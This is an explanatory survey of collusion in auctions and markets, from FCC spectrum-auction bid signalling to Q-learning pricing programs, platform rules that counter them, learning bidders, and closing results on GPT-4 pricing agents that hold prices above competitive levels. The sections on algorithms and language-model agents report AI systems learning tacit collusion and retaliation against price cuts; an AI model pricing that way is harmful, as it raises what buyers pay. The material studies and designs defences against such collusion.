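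The FCC's rules prohibited bidders from disclosing their strategies to each other "in any manner". In December the agency told all the bidders about the complaint and asked them to check whether they were following the rules. In October 1997 it proposed a penalty of $650,000 against Mercury. According to RCR Wireless News' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine from FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*, this was $50,000 per signal, which implies 13 signals. Mercury admitted using the codes but argued that many other bidders did the same. The FCC let Mercury have all the licences it had won, because Mercury had been open about its conduct and seemed to have believed that the rules allowed it (*Memorandum Opinion and Order on Reconsideration*, 1997).

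In 1998 the FCC also withdrew the penalty, saying that Mercury had not had fair notice that the rule covered coded bids. Ginsburg upheld the decision letting Mercury keep the Lubbock licence, although he thought the rule probably did prohibit what Mercury had done. The Department of Justice sued Mercury, Omnipoint and 21st Century in November 1998 and settled the same day. The proposed settlements banned them from putting codes in future bids, but the Department decided that seeking damages wasn't worth the cost and risk of a trial. With neither a penalty nor damages to deter coded bids, the FCC had to change the auction itself.

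### Removing the digits, then the names

Starting with its sixteenth auction, the FCC stopped letting companies type in their own bids. With click-box bidding, a company chooses from a fixed list, which for years contained nine amounts per licence. The lowest is the minimum acceptable bid, and the others are roughly 1.1 times that, 1.2 times that and so on. A company can no longer spell out a market number in the digits of its bid. If the minimum were $316,000, the next two choices would be about $348,000 and $379,000, so choosing a higher amount as a signal would cost tens of thousands of dollars. The FCC also limited withdrawals.

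Companies could still retaliate without codes. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) gives an example from the AWS-1 auction of 2006. Cavalier Wireless bid on Hawaii, which T-Mobile had held since round 55. In round 117, T-Mobile took Hawaii back and also made its only bid of the auction on Columbia, Missouri, which Cavalier had held since round 62. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again.

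The FCC had considered hiding bidders' identities in that auction unless there was enough competition. It measured competition by dividing the amount of spectrum that bidders were eligible to buy by the amount for sale, and set the threshold at 3. The ratio came to 3.04, so the FCC published everything as usual. In the 700 MHz auction of 2008, it published only the highest bid on each licence after each round and kept the bidders' names secret until the end.

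Bajari and Yeo compared four spectrum auctions. They counted bids above the minimum because companies can use such bids to signal to rivals or intimidate them, and they searched the last two auctions for retaliation.

| | C block, 1995–96 | Auction 35, 2000–01 | AWS-1, 2006 | 700 MHz, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click-box bidding | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden identities | No | No | No | Yes |
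| Bids above the minimum | 48.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| Retaliation, loosest definition | – | – | 317 | 275 |
| Retaliation, strictest definition | – | – | 38 | 17 |

Bids above the minimum almost disappeared after the FCC introduced click-box bidding. But the C-block auction also had many small bidders and no minimum opening bids, unlike the later auctions. The even lower figure for the 700 MHz auction is weak evidence about the effect of hiding bidders' identities, because companies there could choose from at most three amounts per licence.

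Retaliation fell by more than a comparison of the raw counts would show, because the 700 MHz auction had more than twice as many bids as the AWS-1 auction. By the strictest definition, episodes of retaliation fell from about 2.3 to 0.5 per thousand bids. Some of the 17 episodes in the 700 MHz auction were probably coincidences, since companies usually couldn't know whom they were bidding against, though the definition presumably picked up some coincidences in the AWS-1 auction too. Bajari and Yeo think the rule changes made collusion harder, but they stress that the industry and the licences also changed between auctions, and that companies may have found subtler ways to collude.

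Hiding bidders' names also deprived honest bidders of useful information. Marshall and Marx, in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, explain that a company can use its rivals' identities to predict which technical standard they will adopt in each area. A licence is worth more if neighbouring networks use the same standard, because customers can use their phones on those networks more easily and phones are cheaper when manufacturers make more of them. MetroPCS and other bidders told the FCC that small companies needed to know who else was bidding so that they could reassure their lenders. Cramton, whose research had documented the signalling, argued on behalf of AT&T that secrecy would make the auction less efficient. Bajari and Yeo do not estimate the size of these losses.

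Bidders in the 700 MHz auction could still see the highest price on each licence, so they kept some of the information that open rounds were meant to provide. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that the FCC could have attracted more competition to the DEF auction, without hiding any information, by offering small companies their discounts on the D and E blocks as well as on the F block.

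## Pricing algorithms on a platform that chooses which offers buyers see

Unlike the companies in the spectrum auctions, which employed people who could recognise a threat, a pricing program on an online marketplace may start with no information about its market and learn only from prices and its own profits. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used a simulated market to test whether such programs would still learn to keep prices high by retaliating against price cuts. Researchers still disagree about the answer, and many have reused the simulated market to test what a platform can do about high prices.

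### Sellers that learn from profit alone

Two sellers offer similar products, which cost each of them 1 to supply. In every round both set a price, and each buyer picks one of the products or buys nothing. The share of buyers who choose seller $i$ is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(2-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(2-p_2)/\mu} + 1},$$

where $p_i$ is the seller's price and $\mu$ measures how different the products are. When $\mu$ is small, a slightly lower price attracts many more buyers. Calvano and colleagues set $\mu = 1/4$. The one-shot equilibrium price is then 1.473, at which each seller earns 0.223 a round. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.925 and earn 0.337 on each.

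Each seller is a Q-learner with 15 possible prices and a discount factor of 0.95. It remembers the two prices from the previous round, so it faces 225 possible states and keeps 3,375 estimates. It sets prices at random at first and experiments less and less over time. A session ends when neither seller's strategy has changed for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues then compute the profit gain

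$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the sellers' average profit, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit.

The profit gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination of learning settings tested. In the main case it averaged 85%, so each seller earned about 0.32 a round. Random swings in demand reduced the gain to between 70% and 80%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

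### What happens after a price cut

To find out why neither seller undercuts the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single round, then let both return to their learned strategies. Suppose both have been charging 1.78 and earning 0.323 per round. The most profitable cut is to about 1.6, which earns the first seller 0.355 in that round. In the next round, the other seller drops its price to about 1.54, the first charges about the same, and each earns only 0.25. The first seller has gained 0.032 in one round and lost 0.073 in the next, and prices take several more rounds to recover. Over 95% of such cuts were unprofitable, and on average they lowered the seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4%.

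Grim trigger, which punishes a price cut forever, would not work here because sellers that experiment will eventually undercut each other by accident. A punishment only has to last until the loss it causes exceeds the gain from cutting the price. In 92% of sessions, the sellers returned to their usual prices from any starting point.

The response to small cuts is the strongest evidence that prices do not simply drift back to their usual level. If one seller cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.74, both charge about 1.55 in the next round. A simple drift back would not lower prices further first.

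### Punishment or a failure to learn

Prices can also stay high because sellers have not discovered that undercutting is profitable. This can happen when they try the same prices at the same time, as identical deterministic algorithms do. Suppose two sellers each charge 1.925. If one alone cut its price to 1.473, it would earn 0.368 instead of 0.337. But if both always try the lower price together, each earns 0.223 and learns that cutting its price reduces its earnings.

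High prices can also result from too little exploration. A Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken, so its estimate for a price cut may date from when its rival was still pricing at random. Economists call high prices "genuine" collusion if a threat of punishment supports them, and "spurious" collusion if they come from such failures to learn.

One way to tell these apart is to remove the sellers' memory, which makes punishment impossible, or to make them short-sighted, which makes it pointless. When Calvano and colleagues removed the memory, the profit gain almost disappeared. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, it dropped to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the limited choice of prices. But in an earlier study they cite, by Waltman and Kaymak, short-sighted Q-learners without memory restricted output even more than other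 learners did, which punishment can't explain.

A second test is to calculate how much each seller could gain by changing its final strategy while its rival's stays the same. In about half of the sessions in the main case, neither seller could gain anything, and the average loss from not changing was only 0.2%. Profits also tended to be highest when the sellers explored a lot, and with three sellers, more exploration raised the profit gain from 64% to about 75%. This suggests that the high prices weren't caused by too little exploration, since more of it should then have lowered them.

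The sellers' behaviour after other disturbances is harder to interpret. When both sellers depart from their usual prices at once, neither has taken advantage of the other, yet prices still fall and then recover. Part of the apparent punishment may therefore be whatever pricing the estimates happen to produce in unfamiliar situations.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) summarise the main objections in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Abada and colleagues argue that poor exploration drove the original result, and they criticise the test for relying on a one-round price cut, but Calvano and colleagues also tried five-round cuts, with similar results. Asker and colleagues found that prices depend heavily on how the programs learn, and that sellers that account for their competitors' behaviour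 when updating their estimates may price more competitively.

The choice of algorithm also affects whether sellers collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2024), sellers that used neural networks always colluded in a market with limited production capacity. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, they colluded in some runs and competed in others. A 2025 study by Deng, Schiffer and Bichler reports that such sellers generally settle closer to the competitive price than ordinary Q-learners do, and that high prices are less likely when the two sellers use different methods.

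Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, gave the sellers different learning settings and found that they rarely all earned more than competitive profits. Sellers could avoid these differences by buying the same trained program or agreeing on their settings, but Grondin and colleagues cite a US Federal Trade Commission brief that treats both as illegal under existing rules. They also report that high prices return if a seller's program learns to model its rivals. A mixture of algorithms may therefore protect buyers only until sellers adopt such programs.

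Slow learning is another weak point. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, sellers that explored moderately needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which would take about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Prices start to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale remains an open question. A firm might also prefer a program that learns faster but less well. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma simulated by Grondin and colleagues, an agent that stopped exploring early earned about 17% more over a million rounds than one that eventually found the best outcome.

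The evidence of punishment in the original simulations seems fairly strong, but we can't infer much from it about markets where sellers use different software. Ideally, a platform's remedy should work whether or not sellers are punishing each other.

### Showing only the cheaper seller

A platform can make undercutting more profitable by showing the cheaper seller to more buyers. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) study two rules of this kind, in theory and with Q-learning sellers. In their 2020 working paper of the same title, they define the simpler rule, price-directed prominence, as showing buyers only the $k$ sellers with the lowest prices.

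Buyers get lower prices but less choice. Consumer surplus, which is what buyers gain from their purchases beyond what they pay, captures both effects. If two sellers compete and the platform shows only the cheaper one, both lower their prices to their cost of 1, and consumer surplus rises from 0.715 to about 1.005. With many competing sellers, buyers gain as long as the platform shows at least 37% of the sellers.

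However, the rule harms buyers if the two sellers collude perfectly. The sellers charge 1.80 instead of 1.925, and each gets half of the displays. Consumer surplus falls from 0.327 to 0.292 because the lower price doesn't make up for the missing product. The sellers can sustain this arrangement with any discount factor above 1/2. Programs that can change prices every few minutes have an effective discount factor close to 1, so the rule is least reliable when sellers are best able to collude.

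### Protecting the seller that undercuts

The second rule, dynamic price-directed prominence, weakens the punishment itself. The lowest-priced seller gets the display and keeps it in later rounds as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a fixed amount.

Suppose the cushion is 0.3. A seller that holds the display can keep it while charging 1.3, because a rival would have to charge less than 1, which is below cost, to take it. The seller then earns 0.283 in every round. Two sellers that share the display at 1.80 earn only 0.276 each on average, so either would do better by undercutting the other and then keeping the display at 1.3, however patient they are. Johnson and colleagues prove that, with a suitable cushion, sellers can't sustain any price above cost.

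The sellers didn't go that far in the simulations, but the dynamic rule worked much better than the simple one. The table compares both rules with a market where buyers see both sellers.

| Products | Rule | Price | Consumer surplus | Settings in which buyers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less similar ($\mu = 1/4$) | Simple | −7% | −7% | 13% |
| Less similar ($\mu = 1/4$) | Dynamic | −18% | +25% | 68% |
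| More similar ($\mu = 1/20$) | Simple | −8% | +35% | 83% |
| More similar ($\mu = 1/20$) | Dynamic | −15% | +75% | 80% |

The price and surplus columns use one set of learning parameters. The simple rule's results are for applying it to all buyers. The dynamic rule's results are for the share of buyers at which it worked best, 96% for the less similar products and 99% for the more similar ones. The last column covers 10,000 combinations of learning parameters, with 70% of buyers seeing only one seller.

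The dynamic rule did much worse when it applied to every buyer, because the hidden seller then sold nothing over a wide range of prices and couldn't learn which of them was better. A very large cushion caused a similar problem, although in theory it should do no harm. When the sellers could keep track of who held the protected position, they learned better, and the largest gain in consumer surplus for the less similar products rose from 25% to 50%. A platform that uses such a rule should therefore explain it to sellers and make sure that every price they might try affects their sales.

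With three sellers of less similar products, the simple rule never helped buyers, while the dynamic rule helped them in 98% of the settings.

A platform that takes a share of sellers' revenue may not want lower prices. In these simulations, both rules reduced revenue per shopper. With the less similar products, the dynamic rule would raise total revenue only if each 1% increase in consumer surplus attracted at least 2% more shoppers. With the more similar products, about 0.3% more shoppers would be enough.

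In *On the Disclosure of Promotion Value in Platforms with Learning Sellers* (Gur, Macnamara and Saban, 2019), the platform chooses both how to display offers and what to tell sellers about the value of a prominent position. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao) studies sellers whose algorithms set prices and bid for advertising. The algorithms still collude, but prices can be lower when consumers consider fewer products.

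### A platform that learns its own rule

Johnson's rules hide some sellers from buyers. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) look for a rule that can show them all. Their platform sets a price threshold and shows every seller whose price is at or below it.

If the platform knows that the sellers' cost is 1, it can set a threshold slightly above 1, and both sellers will charge about that much in equilibrium. But if their cost rises to 1.4, neither can sell at a profit and the market closes. Brero and colleagues therefore let the threshold depend on the prices that sellers charge, and they use reinforcement learning to find a good rule for setting it.

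The platform can't judge a rule until the sellers have adapted to it. The Stackelberg POMDP solves this by making the sellers' learning part of the platform's own decision problem. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state. Here the platform sees prices but not the sellers' estimates. Each training episode has three steps:

1. The platform applies its current rule for 50,000 rounds while the sellers learn. It gets no reward.
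2. The sellers stop learning, and the platform receives the consumer surplus from the next 30 rounds as its reward.
3. The platform adjusts its rule, and the sellers start exploring again.

Training lasts 50 million rounds, or about 1,000 episodes. Brero and colleagues also tried a platform that learned alongside the sellers and received a reward every round, but it did no better than Johnson's dynamic rule. Like the baseline designer in Yang's experiments, this platform received rewards for its rules at the wrong time.

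To save computing time, the sellers could choose from only five prices, and the lowest profitable one was about 1.24. If both sellers charge that price and buyers see both, consumer surplus is about 0.94. A rule that shows only one seller can't achieve more than about 0.77 unless that seller charges less than its cost. Both of Johnson's rules increased consumer surplus, and the dynamic one increased it more. The learned rules brought it close to 0.94, with buyers seeing both sellers and both charging the lowest profitable price.

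The platform learned about as well when it had no access to the sellers' estimates, so it could in principle train on a real marketplace. But it would have to try hundreds of rules, some of them bad, on real buyers and sellers. The simulated sellers also had much less time to adapt than those of Calvano and colleagues. After 50,000 rounds, the simulated sellers would still have chosen about 60% of their prices at random, so the researchers switched off this experimentation before measuring consumer surplus. These sellers had less to learn, with only 125 estimates each, but a rule trained on them might not work against sellers that had years to adapt.

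Brero and colleagues then raised the sellers' cost to 1.38 and to 1.67 without retraining the platform. A fixed threshold left buyers with no surplus. A threshold that depended on prices worked much better, provided the platform had seen random prices in 40% of the reward rounds during training. With that training, the platform learned to show sellers with higher prices in some situations, while still preventing most collusion at the original cost.

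*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to markets where the platform doesn't know the sellers' costs. The learned display rules gave buyers 8.4% more surplus on average than the best fixed price cap. That is a useful gain, but a platform that wants a simple rule could reasonably settle for the cap.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove that the best policy in the platform's training problem is the best rule the platform could commit to, given how the sellers learn. For this to hold, the platform must not remember which phase of training it is in, or it could apply one rule while the sellers learn and another while it collects its reward. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy, and sellers that learn differently, such as those built on language models, may respond differently to the rule.

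### Evidence from petrol stations

Much less evidence comes from real markets. Pricing software became common at German petrol stations in 2017, and Assad and colleagues estimated that it raised average profit margins by 9%. Grondin and colleagues object that studies of this kind can't distinguish collusion from better pricing, because a company may adopt a better model of demand at the same time as a learning algorithm.

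Assad and colleagues also found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors, and where there were two stations, only if both had adopted the software. These findings make better pricing a less likely explanation. A better model of demand should also have helped stations without competitors. Still, they had to use changes in stations' pricing to infer which ones had adopted the software, and they can't tell from higher margins whether the programs punished price cuts.

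### Auditing a seller's regret

A regulator may not need to know why prices are high. In 2024, Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed auditing pricing algorithms by estimating their regret from sales data. Suppose the two sellers in Calvano and colleagues' model both charge 1.78 for 1,000 rounds. Each earns 323, but would have earned 355 by charging 1.6 against the same rival prices. The difference of 32 is the seller's regret. It stays the same share of profit however long this continues, so both sellers fail the audit, whether they kept prices high to avoid punishment or because they never learned that undercutting is profitable.

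The auditor has to know the sellers' costs. If a seller with a cost of 1 could convince the auditor that its cost was 1.35, it would pass the audit while charging 1.78, because that would then be its best response to a rival charging 1.78. The auditor also needs to estimate what the seller would have earned at other prices, which requires some variation in the seller's past prices. And it has to audit every seller, as the example of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed.

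### Restricting what the algorithm may use

Another approach is to restrict the data that pricing software can use. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and renters and governments accused the company of helping landlords collude. The settlement with RealPage that the Justice Department announced in November 2025 prohibits the software from using competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent. The company may still train its models on such data if they are at least 12 months old.

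The settlement has not ended all the litigation. A group of states has asked a federal court in North Carolina to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement makes their claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In a separate class action by renters, a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

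A ban on nonpublic data would not have affected the simulated sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study, which saw only each other's past prices. Amazon lets sellers look up current and past prices automatically. If a platform withdrew this service, it would be harder for pricing programs to retaliate against price cuts, but sellers could still collect the prices that buyers see.

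## Auctions with learning bidders: which result to reveal

Hiding rivals' prices can make it harder for sellers to punish each other, but having too little information about rivals can also lead learners to prices that benefit them. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found this in simulated auctions, where giving bidders more information restored competition. Their work was motivated by online advertising, where software may enter thousands of auctions a day for a single advertiser.

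### Two bidders and 19 possible bids

In each auction, two bidders compete for an item worth 1 to both. Each chooses a bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The higher bid wins, and ties are broken at random. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the loser's bid in a second-price auction. In a single auction of either kind, it is an equilibrium for both to bid 0.95, so the two formats should bring in about the same revenue.

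Each bidder is a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.99. It keeps one estimate per bid, sees only its own payoff and updates only the estimate for the bid it just made. The estimates start very high, so the bidder tries every bid early on. It also bids at random in 2.5% of auctions at first, and less often over time.

Across 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, average revenue settled at 0.95 in the second-price auctions and 0.24 in the first-price ones. At those averages, each bidder earns 0.025 per auction in the second-price format and about 0.38 in the first-price format.

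### Why only first-price bids stay low

The table gives a bidder's average payoff when its rival bids 0.30.

| Own bid | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Suppose both bidders have been bidding 0.30 in a first-price auction. The first happens to try 0.35, wins every time and switches to it. The second now earns nothing at 0.30, so it tries other bids until it also reaches 0.35. Each then wins half the time and earns 0.325 per auction. But the first bidder hasn't updated its estimate for 0.30 since that bid earned it 0.35 per auction, so 0.30 looks better and it switches back.

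Returning to lower bids takes some luck, because the second bidder's estimate for 0.30 fell while that bidder was losing, and both bidders have to try a lower bid at about the same time. When they do, each finds that the lower bid earns more, and they stay there for a while. Bids therefore keep moving among several low levels.

In a first-price auction, the winner also has an incentive to lower its bid. If it bids 0.60 and its rival bids 0.30, dropping to 0.35 raises its payoff from 0.40 to 0.65. In a second-price auction, it earns 0.70 at either bid, so it has no reason to lower its bid, and the rival can win only by bidding higher. Bids rise until both reach 0.95. If one bidder then experiments with a lower bid, the other has no reason to follow.

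The bidders do not signal to each other. Neither remembers the previous auction, so neither can respond to a particular bid or punish it, and neither bids to influence what the other infers. Their estimates become linked only because each bidder's payoff depends on both bids. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* calls this link "spontaneous coupling". In its model of keyword auctions, the same link can lead advertisers to divide the market, so that each wins some of the keywords.

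A theory based on threats would not have predicted the gap between the formats, because it implies that second-price auctions should be more vulnerable to collusion. With 19 possible bids, patient bidders who see each other's bids can use grim trigger to keep bids at 0.05 if their discount factor is at least 0.49 in a first-price auction or 0.51 in a second-price one. Taking turns to win requires a discount factor of at least 0.63 in a first-price auction but only 0.03 in a second-price one, because the designated winner in a second-price auction can bid 0.95 and pay 0.05, which leaves its rival nothing to gain by outbidding it.

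### Ruling out other explanations

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested their account by changing the simulation in several ways. In a second-price auction, bidding 0.95 is never worse than any other bid, which might make the format easier to learn. They therefore tried auctions in which the winner pays a mixture of the two bids, where no bid is always at least as good as the others. Learners still reached the competitive outcome when the price was close to the losing bid.

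Another possible explanation was that first-price bidders rarely find a profitable deviation, since only some higher bids are profitable. Letting bidders try only the bids next to their current one removed this difference between the formats, but the results hardly changed. Starting both bidders at 0.40 didn't keep second-price bids low either, provided the bidders explored enough. An artificial push towards low bids during exploration did lower second-price bids, which supports the explanation based on the winner lowering its bid.

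First-price bids stop above 0.05 because a bid of 0.05 almost never wins while the rival is trying bids at random. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added bids below zero, which no bidder settles on, low bids won more often during exploration and both bidders settled on 0.05 more often.

A reserve price, the lowest bid the auctioneer will accept, has a similar side effect. With a reserve of 0.20, the bidders could no longer settle below it, but the unusable bids under it helped them coordinate just above it. Adding a third bidder made low bids harder to sustain, though low bids returned when the discount factor rose to 0.999.

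### Telling bidders the highest competing bid

When Google moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019, it also began telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won. A bidder that knows this can work out what every possible bid would have earned. The table shows these payoffs in a first-price auction before and after a rival raises its bid from 0.30 to 0.35.

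| Own bid | Rival bids 0.30 | Rival bids 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.325 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Without this information, a bidder that has moved to 0.35 still believes that 0.30 earns 0.35. With it, the bidder sees that 0.30 would now earn nothing. It updates the estimate for every bid $a$ after each auction:

$$Q_{t+1}(a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(a) + \alpha\big[R_t(a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_t(a')\big],$$

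where $R_t(a)$ is the payoff that $a$ would have earned and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The term with $\gamma$ is the same for every bid, so it can't change their order. The bidder ends up ranking bids by what they would have earned lately, and it no longer credits a low bid with the profits of an earlier period when both bid low.

Suppose both bidders' estimates match the middle column and both bid 0.35. Each auction moves the estimates 5% of the way towards the right-hand column. After four auctions, the estimated payoff from bidding 0.35 has fallen from 0.65 to 0.59, which is below the 0.60 estimated for bidding 0.40, so both raise their bids to 0.40. They keep raising their bids in this way until both bid 0.90, where each earns 0.05 on average and would earn the same by bidding 0.95. In the simulations, bids settled at about this level.

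### Learners that don't need the extra information

The low first-price bids depend heavily on the Q-learners' starting estimates. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low bids with the original settings, in which every estimate starts at 100. That is the most a bidder could earn, by winning every auction at a price of zero. When the estimates started at zero and the bidders kept exploring at a fixed rate, bids reached the equilibrium range of 0.90 to 0.95. Bids also came close to that range with a discount factor of 0.25, even when the starting estimates were high.

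Bichler and colleagues then tried other algorithms. Two bidders using Exp3 reached equilibrium quickly, although they had no more information than the Q-learners. Exp3 corrects for how rarely it tries a bid by dividing each payoff by the probability of having made that bid, so a payoff of 0.60 from a bid it makes 1% of the time counts as 60. A Q-learner facing an Exp3 bidder also reached equilibrium, though more slowly. Most other pairs reached equilibrium too, but two bidders using UCB1, which favours options it has tried less often, kept bids low, much as the original Q-learners had.

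*Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem about mean-based learners, the kind that a seller can exploit with a free period followed by high prices. It assumes that each bidder's value stays fixed. If at least three bidders share the highest value, their strategies converge to an equilibrium. If two do, the bidders play an equilibrium in almost every auction in the long run, though their strategies may never settle completely. If only one bidder has the highest value, the bidders may not reach an equilibrium at all.

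The proof removes bids one at a time. If three bidders value an item at 10 and bid in whole numbers, bidding 1 is better than bidding 0 whatever the others do, so all three learn to avoid 0. Once nobody bids 0, bidding 2 is better than bidding 1, and so on up to 9.

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove a similar result for two sellers in the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues simulated. The result covers any learner that stops using an action once some other action has almost always done better. It does not cover the Q-learning sellers, because they will accept a lower profit now for a higher one later.

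### Does the ranking of formats survive?

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) compared the two formats across several kinds of bidding software, with two or four bidders. The first row below comes from 1,024 runs with many learning settings, and the second from a smaller experiment that kept those settings fixed.

| Bidding software | First-price revenue relative to second-price |
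|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values | +1% (not significant) |
| Q-learning, changing values | −11% |
| LinUCB, a bandit algorithm | −19% |
| Thompson sampling, another bandit algorithm | −9% |
| Budget pacing, multiplicative rule | +9% |
| Budget pacing, proportional-integral rule | +29% |

With fixed values, average revenue from Q-learners was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price ones, both well below the item's value of 1. Although these averages are close, Rawat's estimates imply that first-price auctions earned about 0.04 less than second-price ones when the discount factor was 0.95, and about 0.05 more when it was zero. This fits the finding of Bichler and colleagues that low bids depend on learners giving weight to the future.

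The last two rows matter most for advertising, where Rawat says pacing software dominates. This software lowers bids when an advertiser is spending its budget too quickly and raises them when spending is too slow. Low bids may therefore reflect tight budgets rather than collusion. In the simulations, budget size affected revenue far more than auction format did.

So the large penalty for first-price auctions seems to be specific to certain learners. But second-price auctions also did better with both bandit algorithms, so the ranking is not only due to Q-learning, although the ranking reverses when bidders manage budgets.

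### Bidders who want a return on their money

Advertisers usually hire firms to bid for them. These firms often maximise return on investment, $(v-p)/p$ for an item worth $v$ bought at price $p$, instead of the payoff $v-p$. For an item worth 1, lowering the price from 0.50 to 0.25 raises the return from 1 to 3 but raises the payoff only from 0.50 to 0.75, so a low price is much more attractive to a firm that maximises return.

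Bichler and colleagues work out the effect for two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with a reserve price of 0.05. In equilibrium, a payoff-maximising bidder with a value of 1 bids about 0.50 in a first-price auction. A return-maximising bidder with the same value bids

$$\frac{1}{1-\ln 0.05} \approx 0.25.$$

In a second-price auction, both kinds of bidder bid their full value. If just one of the two bidders maximises its return, moving from second-price to first-price can cut revenue by 30%. The revenue gap shrinks as more bidders compete.

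Some ad exchanges reported losing revenue after switching to first-price auctions. Those losses are weak evidence of collusion, since bidders who maximise their return would lower their bids even in equilibrium. An exchange also can't see what an impression is worth to each advertiser, and exchanges switched at different times while demand was changing.

### What a platform can conclude

A platform shouldn't choose between the formats based on simulations with one algorithm. It first needs to know whether its bidders learn from payoffs, manage budgets or maximise returns. Attracting more bidders is a safer way to raise revenue. In Rawat's four experiments with learning algorithms, going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21% to 57% of the average, and it also raised revenue when bidders had budgets. Reserve prices are less reliable, since they raised revenue from Q-learners with fixed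 values but lowered it with Thompson sampling.

The case for revealing the highest competing bid is plausible but less settled than the original simulations suggest. In Rawat's experiments with fixed values, first-price auctions earned slightly less revenue (by about 0.03) when Q-learners updated every bid at once than when they updated one bid at a time. Rawat varied many settings that Banchio and Skrzypacz held fixed, so it's hard to tell which one explains the different result. Revealing the bid also has no effect if the bidding software ignores it, and Exp3 bidders compete without it.

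Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that disclosure could backfire if bidders use software that remembers past bids, because the software could learn to retaliate, as companies did when the FCC published every bid. Rawat found that letting Q-learners remember the previous winning bid raised revenue by about 0.04 when values were fixed and lowered it by about 0.10 when values changed. The drop might only mean that the learners needed more time because they had more situations to tell apart. Hiding bids wouldn't prevent every scheme, since two bidders can take turns winning even if each knows only whether it won.

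Bidders must also be able to trust what the platform tells them. *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (2026) studies first-price auctions in which a losing bidder sees the higher of the real competing bid and a fake one. Suppose a bidder loses with 0.30 against a real bid of 0.35, but the platform reports a fake bid of 0.60. The bidder would conclude that it needed to bid 0.65, when 0.40 would have won.

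## Language-model agents in markets and repeated games

The Q-learning sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market started with no knowledge of prices and needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. A language model has already learned from its training text that lower prices sell more and that price wars are costly. Its parameters stay fixed during the game, and it adapts by responding to each round's prompt (a text containing its instructions and the market's recent history) and to notes it wrote earlier. The wording of the instructions therefore gives a designer another way to influence prices, but the seller using the model writes them and may prefer high prices. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have already adopted pricing tools that use generative AI.

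### The pricing game with a written prompt

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market, where the cost is 1, the competitive price 1.473 and the monopoly price 1.925. Each agent receives its cost, a price ceiling, and the last 100 rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. It isn't given the demand function or told that its rival is a program. In each round it sets a price and writes down plans and insights, which it gets back in the next round. The agents can communicate only through their prices.

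The researchers compared two prompts. In both, they told the agent that its top priority was the user's long-run profit. In the "profit prompt", they added that it should not undermine profitability. In the "undercutting prompt", they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and noted that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. GPT-4 played 21 sessions of 300 rounds with each prompt.

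Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds with the undercutting prompt and were clearly higher with the profit prompt, in some sessions above the monopoly price. Total profits with the profit prompt came close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents with the profit prompt also said that a lower price sells more, so the extra information in the undercutting prompt doesn't explain the difference.

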